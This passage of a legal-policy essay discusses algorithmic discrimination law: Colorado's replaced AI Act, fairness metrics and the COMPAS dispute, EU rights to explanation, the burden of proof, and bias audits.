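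The Act had few firm supporters. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations, as had Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced it. Legislators could agree only to postpone it, eventually to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the Act. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. Later that month the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It alleged that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended effects on racial and other groups, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

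The word "unlawful" in the definition counts against the first claim. On a natural reading, the Act covered only effects that other laws already prohibited, and added a duty to guard against them. The second claim is stronger. The exemption covered systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers, not to choose among them, but a company could widen its pool by showing a job advert only to one group.

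No judge decided either question before Colorado replaced the Act. The US District Court for the District of Colorado suspended enforcement on 27 April at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado (*Minute Order*, 2026). The state replaced the Act on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). HR Dive reports that the order gave xAI 28 days after new legislation to seek an injunction or amend its complaint. No ruling on the constitutional claims has been reported since.

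### Colorado's second law

The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty of care. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), describes its main provisions. A deployer must tell people before it uses the technology. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. They can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a meaningful human review.

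Suppose the bookkeeper whom the screening software rejected lives in Denver. From January she can find out that software scored her and have a person reconsider her application. That will help if the software misread her employment dates, but much less if it marks down everyone with a long career, because the new law drops the employer's general duty to look for such a pattern.

Colorado has not made the pattern lawful, though, because state discrimination law still applies. If someone wins a case under that law, the developer and the deployer share liability according to fault. An individual cannot sue under SB 26-189 itself, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation of SB 26-189 unless it was knowing or repeated.

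The state held a hearing on the draft implementing rules on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will come only shortly before the law takes effect. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules instead.

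Federal pressure on Colorado continued after the state repealed and replaced its AI Act. In a statement proposed in the summer of 2026, the FTC suggested that AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends may be deceiving consumers, and that federal law may override state laws like Colorado's original Act. Tech Policy Press notes that the original Act did not expressly require any ideological bias. The FTC's theory also assumes that a model's uncorrected output is truthful. If a model gives women low scores because it learned from the hiring records of a company that seldom hired them, correcting it could make it more accurate.

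### New Jersey and Europe

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025, the same month as the Justice Department's rule, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted regulations that spell out liability under state law for unintended effects, including those of automated hiring tools. Employees can also bring such claims in New York, California, Illinois and Minnesota, according to de Kervor and Levine. They doubt that the federal government can override these laws, because Congress itself wrote liability for such effects into federal employment law.

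Indirect discrimination also remains unlawful throughout the EU.

The federal retreat therefore gives little freedom to a company that uses one screening tool across the United States. An applicant in New Jersey can sue if the tool disadvantages women without good reason, but if the company corrects this by favouring women, a rejected man can sue. Whether the company can avoid both claims depends on how it corrects the tool.

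### Does an equal outcome require unequal treatment?

If a company can reduce an unequal effect only by treating people differently based on their group, then holding it liable for that effect requires it to discriminate.

Suppose a retailer's software chooses 120 people to interview from 200 men and 200 women. It has learned to give extra points to applicants who mention ice hockey, because many of the retailer's past managers played it. It selects 72 men and 48 women. The retailer checks its records, finds that hockey players do the job no better than anyone else, and removes the points. The software now selects 62 men and 58 women.

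Ten men have lost interviews, but they had no claim to the advantage they lost. The rule applies equally to every applicant both before and after the change, so women who play hockey also lose their points. The retailer used information about sex only to examine the software, never to score applicants.

The Office of Legal Counsel should accept this result, since it says that practices with no plausible connection to the job can still create liability. Yet in the same opinion it treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it cites a case that applied similar reasoning to sex. Read strictly, the opinion could make the retailer liable whether it keeps the hockey points or removes them. One way to avoid this is to ask whether the retailer would also have removed useless points that favoured women. If so, it removed the hockey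 points because they were useless, even though it checked them because of a gap between the sexes.

Suppose a second retailer leaves the software unchanged but sets the pass mark at 70 for men and 65 for women. It rejects a man who scores 68 and interviews a woman who scores 66. The man would have got the interview if he had been a woman, and the Finnish borrower made the same complaint about his loan. Opponents of effects liability are right to call this discrimination.

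Liability for unequal effects does not require decision-makers to treat people differently by race or sex. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote this liability into employment law, also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex. European law is similar. Indirect discrimination was already unlawful when the CJEU held in *Kalanke* (1995) that a German city could not automatically prefer women over equally qualified men.

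A harder case falls between these two. A developer can often train many models that are about equally accurate, then choose the one with the smallest gap between men and women. Every applicant still faces a single rule, but the developer chose that rule partly for its effect on the two groups. *Ricci* gives the developer some support, because the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The firefighters in *Ricci*, by contrast, had already taken the exam and were relying on the results. The Office of Legal Counsel's broad language about purpose would make the developer's choice much riskier.

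Sometimes a useful criterion produces unequal outcomes and no alternative works as well. Fire departments, for example, need people who can carry heavy equipment, and fewer women than men can. An effects test lets a department keep a strength requirement that matches the work, so the department does not have to pass applicants according to sex to even out the results.

The remaining dispute is over how good the reason for a criterion must be. EU law requires the criterion to be appropriate and necessary, while the Office of Legal Counsel would accept one that is merely helpful. This difference matters greatly for software, because training tends to give weight to anything that improved predictions on past data, even slightly. Even the maker of the hockey model could probably produce a chart in which hockey players stayed a little longer. If such a chart is enough, liability for unequal effects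 will seldom apply to learned proxies. If courts instead ask whether the employer could choose staff equally well without the hockey points, liability will apply to many of these proxies, without requiring anyone to be hired or rejected because of their sex.

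## How discrimination by an algorithm is measured and proved

Someone has to show that the retailer's hockey points put women at a disadvantage before a court can ask whether the retailer needed them. This takes only simple arithmetic because equal numbers of men and women applied. Showing disadvantage is harder when two groups differ in the outcome the software is meant to predict, because the same software can then be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

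### Three measures

Suppose a tool flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. Let *D* = 1 if it flags a person, *Y* = 1 if that person later reoffends, and *G* be the person's group, *a* or *b*. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several measures of fairness for such a tool, including these three:

- *Equal selection rates*: the tool flags the same share of each group, so P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *b*).
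- *Equal error rates*: the tool wrongly flags the same share of those who do not reoffend, so P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *b*). It also misses the same share of those who do, so P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *b*).
- *Equal predictive value*: the same share of flagged people reoffend, so P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = *b*).

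The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which don't measure whether the tool's predictions were correct. Chouldechova considers selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to defend as a standard for predicting crime. Error rates matter most to a defendant who would not have reoffended, because they show how likely the tool was to flag her anyway. A judge who reads the score is more likely to care about predictive value, because "high risk" should mean the same chance of reoffending for every defendant.

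### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, the commercial tool that Wisconsin's judges may consult in sentencing, using the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as low-risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

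Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal predictive value. Of the defendants it rated high-risk, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend.

Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants and found that predictive value was about equal for the two groups when "high-risk" meant a score above 4 out of 10, or any higher cutoff. The groups' error rates were unequal across the range of cutoffs. Some critics thought ProPublica should have used a cutoff of 7 instead of 4, but a large imbalance remained at 7.

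### Why the measures conflict

Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. For a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged members who reoffend, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

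FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2:

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffend** | 500 | 200 |
| **Correctly flagged** | 400 | 160 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 100 | 40 |
| **Do not reoffend** | 500 | 800 |
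| **False positive rate** | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group *a* as in the other group.

Equalising the false positive rates makes either the PPV or the FNR unequal. To bring group *a* down to 5% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 20%. To bring group *b* up to 20% with the same FNR, it would have to flag 160 people wrongly in addition to the 160 it flags correctly. Only half the flags in group *b* would then be correct, compared with 80% in group *a*. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or no flag is ever wrong.

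In the Broward County records, the base rate of recidivism was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups could not also have had equal error rates.

### What the conflict shows about fairness

Unequal false positive rates do not by themselves prove that a tool's designers made a mistake, but the identity does not justify every gap. If PPV and FNR had been equal across groups, Broward County's base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. A court could narrow the gap by using a higher cutoff for Black defendants, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, as the retailer with two pass marks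 did because of sex.

The base rates used in the identity may also be wrong. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group *a* and only 40% of those in group *b*. The records will show base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the table. The tool may then seem equally reliable for both groups, because its flags are checked against the same skewed records.

The same problem arises outside criminal justice. In *Algorithmic Discrimination*, Živković and Ducato describe software that treats punctual employees as good ones, although poorer people may live further from work and so be late more often. If "good" is defined as "punctual", error rates and predictive value cannot reveal any resulting disadvantage to poorer employees.

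How much an unequal error rate matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova models a simple policy in which they get a harsher penalty. If they get three years in prison and everyone else gets one, people in the table who would not reoffend serve an average of 1.4 years in group *a* and 1.1 in group *b*. If the longer sentence is two years, the difference halves, even though the formula is the same. And if a flag brings help finding work instead of a longer sentence, group *a*'s extra false positives benefit it.

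Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Some combinations of fairness measures are mathematically impossible, and people have to choose among the rest. In sentencing, false positives seem the most serious concern, because each one means extra prison time for someone who would not have reoffended.

### Why EU law has no single formula

A legislature could choose one measure and require every company to meet it, but the EU has not. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the Act stresses avoiding discrimination without setting a metric, and expect the uncertainty about liability to deter investment.

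Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European equality law depends too much on context to be reduced to one formula. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a disadvantage must be.

Suppose an employer uses the same software to fill office and warehouse jobs. For the office jobs, 300 women and 100 men apply, and the software selects 20% of each group. For the warehouse jobs, 100 women and 300 men apply, and it selects 60% of each group. Overall it selects 30% of the women and 50% of the men, but within each type of job the rates are equal. Comparing applicants within each type seems right if they chose freely between the jobs, but it would hide the discrimination if the employer steered women towards the office jobs, and no formula can determine which happened.

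Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose that companies report *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, within categories such as type of job. In one example, women make up 58% of everyone rejected and 38% of everyone accepted, but the two shares are equal within each type of job. A judge could use these figures as evidence and still decide which comparison matters.

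This is a good argument against a compulsory formula, but companies still need a way to test their tools before anyone sues them. Teodorescu and colleagues suggest a public platform on which companies would report several measures side by side after a yearly self-assessment. That would suit a contextual law better than a single required number, provided the definitions are right. Their table defines "equalized odds" as equal true positive and false negative rates, but the usual definition includes the false positive rate. True positive and false negative rates always add up to 100%, so a tool could pass their version even if its false positive rates differed between groups as much as those of COMPAS.

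Employers never learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job, so they can seldom calculate full error rates. Selection rates are therefore often the best evidence in a hiring case.

### Testing for bias needs sensitive data

All three measures require the tester to know who belongs to which group. An employer that does not record ethnicity, for example, cannot tell whether its software is using postcodes as a proxy for it.

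The GDPR requires a specific legal basis for processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. The AI Act originally provided this basis only for providers of high-risk systems. In its July 2026 amendment, the European Union extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Its stated reason is that bias can also come from how deployers use a system, and from systems outside the high-risk category.

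The new Article 4a allows this use of sensitive data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, control access, and replace names with codes or take similar measures. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article does not require the companies newly covered by the legal basis to test for bias, so an employer that prefers not to know whether its system is biased can choose not to test it.

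The privacy objection is that a company can use the same data to discriminate that it uses to detect discrimination. The Dutch benefits office knew whether applicants were Dutch citizens, and its risk model counted this against those who were not. A list of employees' religions could also leak, or a later manager could misuse it. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities responded to the proposed amendment by asking for a clearly limited scope, robust safeguards and a test of strict necessity, according to the legal news site National Law Review. Mondaq, a legal publisher, reports that they supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to implement but warned that this must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

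The final text keeps the test of strict necessity and applies the existing safeguards to the newly covered companies. One safeguard could make testing less useful, because it bars companies from transmitting the data to other parties or letting them access it. Read literally, this stops an employer with 20 applicants from an ethnic minority from pooling its records with those of the vendor's other customers, even though 20 people are too few to reveal most patterns. It would also seem to stop the employer from giving the records to an independent research body, which might keep them more safely than the employer can.

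### Finding out that software was used

The bookkeeper rejected by the screening software has no access to these figures. Suppose she lives in the EU and the software does mark down long careers. To win a discrimination case, she has to learn that software scored her, find out why her score was low, and produce enough evidence for a court to demand a justification from the employer.

If software scored a job applicant, her rejection email probably does not mention it. From December 2027 the AI Act will require employers to tell applicants about high-risk systems that help to make decisions about them. The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions. It also lets the applicant request the personal data the employer holds about her, which should include her score. The employer normally has a month to reply.

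But she has to think of asking, and most claims like hers probably end here.

### What the employer must explain

Someone who asks for an explanation of an automated decision can rely on a ruling about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the case, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not properly explained the logic of the assessment or justified withholding it, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the formula, the value assigned to each fact about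 CK, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

SCHUFA had already brought credit scores like CK's under Article 22 of the GDPR. But as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes, that judgment did not determine how much people may learn about the logic behind the scores. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), holding that a person subject to a solely automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation "actually applied". The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The organisation cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain.

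The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result. For instance, Svea Ekonomi would have revealed its discrimination by telling the Finnish borrower that he would have met its criteria if he had been a woman.

An organisation that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. SCHUFA's refusal to reveal its factors and weights would therefore no longer be final. But a judge may still let the applicant see only part of the material. CK also waited more than five years after her first court victory for this ruling.

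The bookkeeper also has a problem that CK did not have, because a recruiter confirmed her rejection. The employer can argue that the recruiter made the decision, so the right to this explanation does not apply. She can reply that a recruiter with 48 seconds for each file was not meaningfully involved. But if the court wants evidence that recruiters nearly always follow the score, she needs information that only the employer has.

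The explanation may also be true but of little use as evidence. An employer could tell her that she would have passed with a certificate in an accounting program, without mentioning her long career. She should therefore ask what her score would have been with the same qualifications and ten fewer years of work.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those for hiring and credit scoring, even if the decision is not solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*.

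For the bookkeeper, this avoids the argument about the recruiter. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, says that BEUC called for this right and that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The "main elements" of a decision may not be enough for that. An employer could describe the software's role by saying that it ranked applicants, without explaining the bookkeeper's rank. The employer may not know the reason for that rank if the vendor keeps the model secret.

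The start date of the right in Article 86 is also unclear. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*). FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not change for provisions without their own date, so on a plain reading Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

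An employer has two arguments against this reading. The first is that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the article that defines high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections. The second is that the wording of the exemption for older systems covers almost the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. If a court accepts the second argument, the bookkeeper may have no right to an explanation under Article 86 for as long as her employer's software stays much the same.

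### Shifting the burden of proof

If she does learn that her long career lowered her score, the EU's equality directives require her only to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate or, in a case of indirect discrimination, that it had a good enough justification.

Her explanation might be enough to establish such a presumption. Older people have usually worked for longer, so a court can see without statistics that taking points off for long careers puts them at a disadvantage. The employer would then have to justify the deduction. If the software had used 200 inputs that were each only loosely related to age, she would need figures on how it treated other applicants.

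The equality directives do not generally entitle a rejected applicant to the employer's figures. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer in her forties applied twice for the same job in Germany and was never interviewed, although the employer did not dispute that she was qualified. The CJEU held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But a court could count the employer's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts that point to discrimination, a risk that an employer can reduce by sending a polite reply with little information in it.

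An older ruling, *Danfoss* (1989), could help more. Female employees could not tell how their employer set individual pay supplements. The CJEU held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A court could apply the same reasoning to opaque screening software. However, the employees in *Danfoss* had average pay figures, while the bookkeeper has only her own rejection. Her claim is likely to fail at this stage unless the explanation mentions her long career or somebody else has tested the software.

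She may also run out of time to claim. In *Bulicke* (2010), the CJEU accepted in principle a German rule that gave job applicants two months to claim for discrimination. An employer has one month to answer a data request and can take two more if the request is complex, so the explanation could arrive after the deadline for her claim. A court might count the two months only from when she learned of the discrimination, but she might then have to argue about that date as well.

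Even a claimant who wins may not receive much. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a case about sex discrimination, the CJEU allowed countries to cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination. For many people, that amount would not justify the cost and risk of going to court.

### Audits, regulators and equality bodies

An auditor can test software for discrimination with fictional CVs, which requires no sensitive data about real people. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in career length and runs them through the software. If it passes 300 of the CVs with shorter careers and 200 of those with longer ones, there is little doubt that career length caused the difference. But the auditor needs data on real outcomes to find out how many actual applicants lost an interview, or to discover a proxy that nobody thought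 to include in the fictional CVs.

A company that pays for its own audit can choose which measure to report. Northpointe could truthfully report equal predictive value while leaving out the unequal error rates, so a useful audit would publish all three measures and the number of people each is based on. Teodorescu and colleagues also warn of "fairwashing", in which tools meant to explain a model make a biased model look unbiased.

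A data protection authority can order a company to hand over all the information needed for an investigation, including material that the company would withhold from an applicant as a trade secret. It can also stop a practice for everyone. But investigations are slow too. The Uber drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came six years later. The fine goes to the state, so the drivers would have to claim compensation separately.

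Equality bodies can combine an investigation with a discrimination case. Under the amended AI Act, they can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain the documentation that the Act requires, and the authority must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. They also keep any existing powers to ask companies directly. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian equality body sued a garage door manufacturer after one of its directors said publicly that the company would not hire immigrants as fitters. The CJEU held that the statements could be direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward, and that they were enough to shift the burden of proof.

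Discriminatory software comes with no such announcement, so an equality body needs test results or a company's internal records instead. It also needs staff who can interpret this evidence, and it has to choose among many possible cases. A complaint like the bookkeeper's can help it choose, even if she could not have won by herself. The Finnish borrower won because the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took up his complaint.
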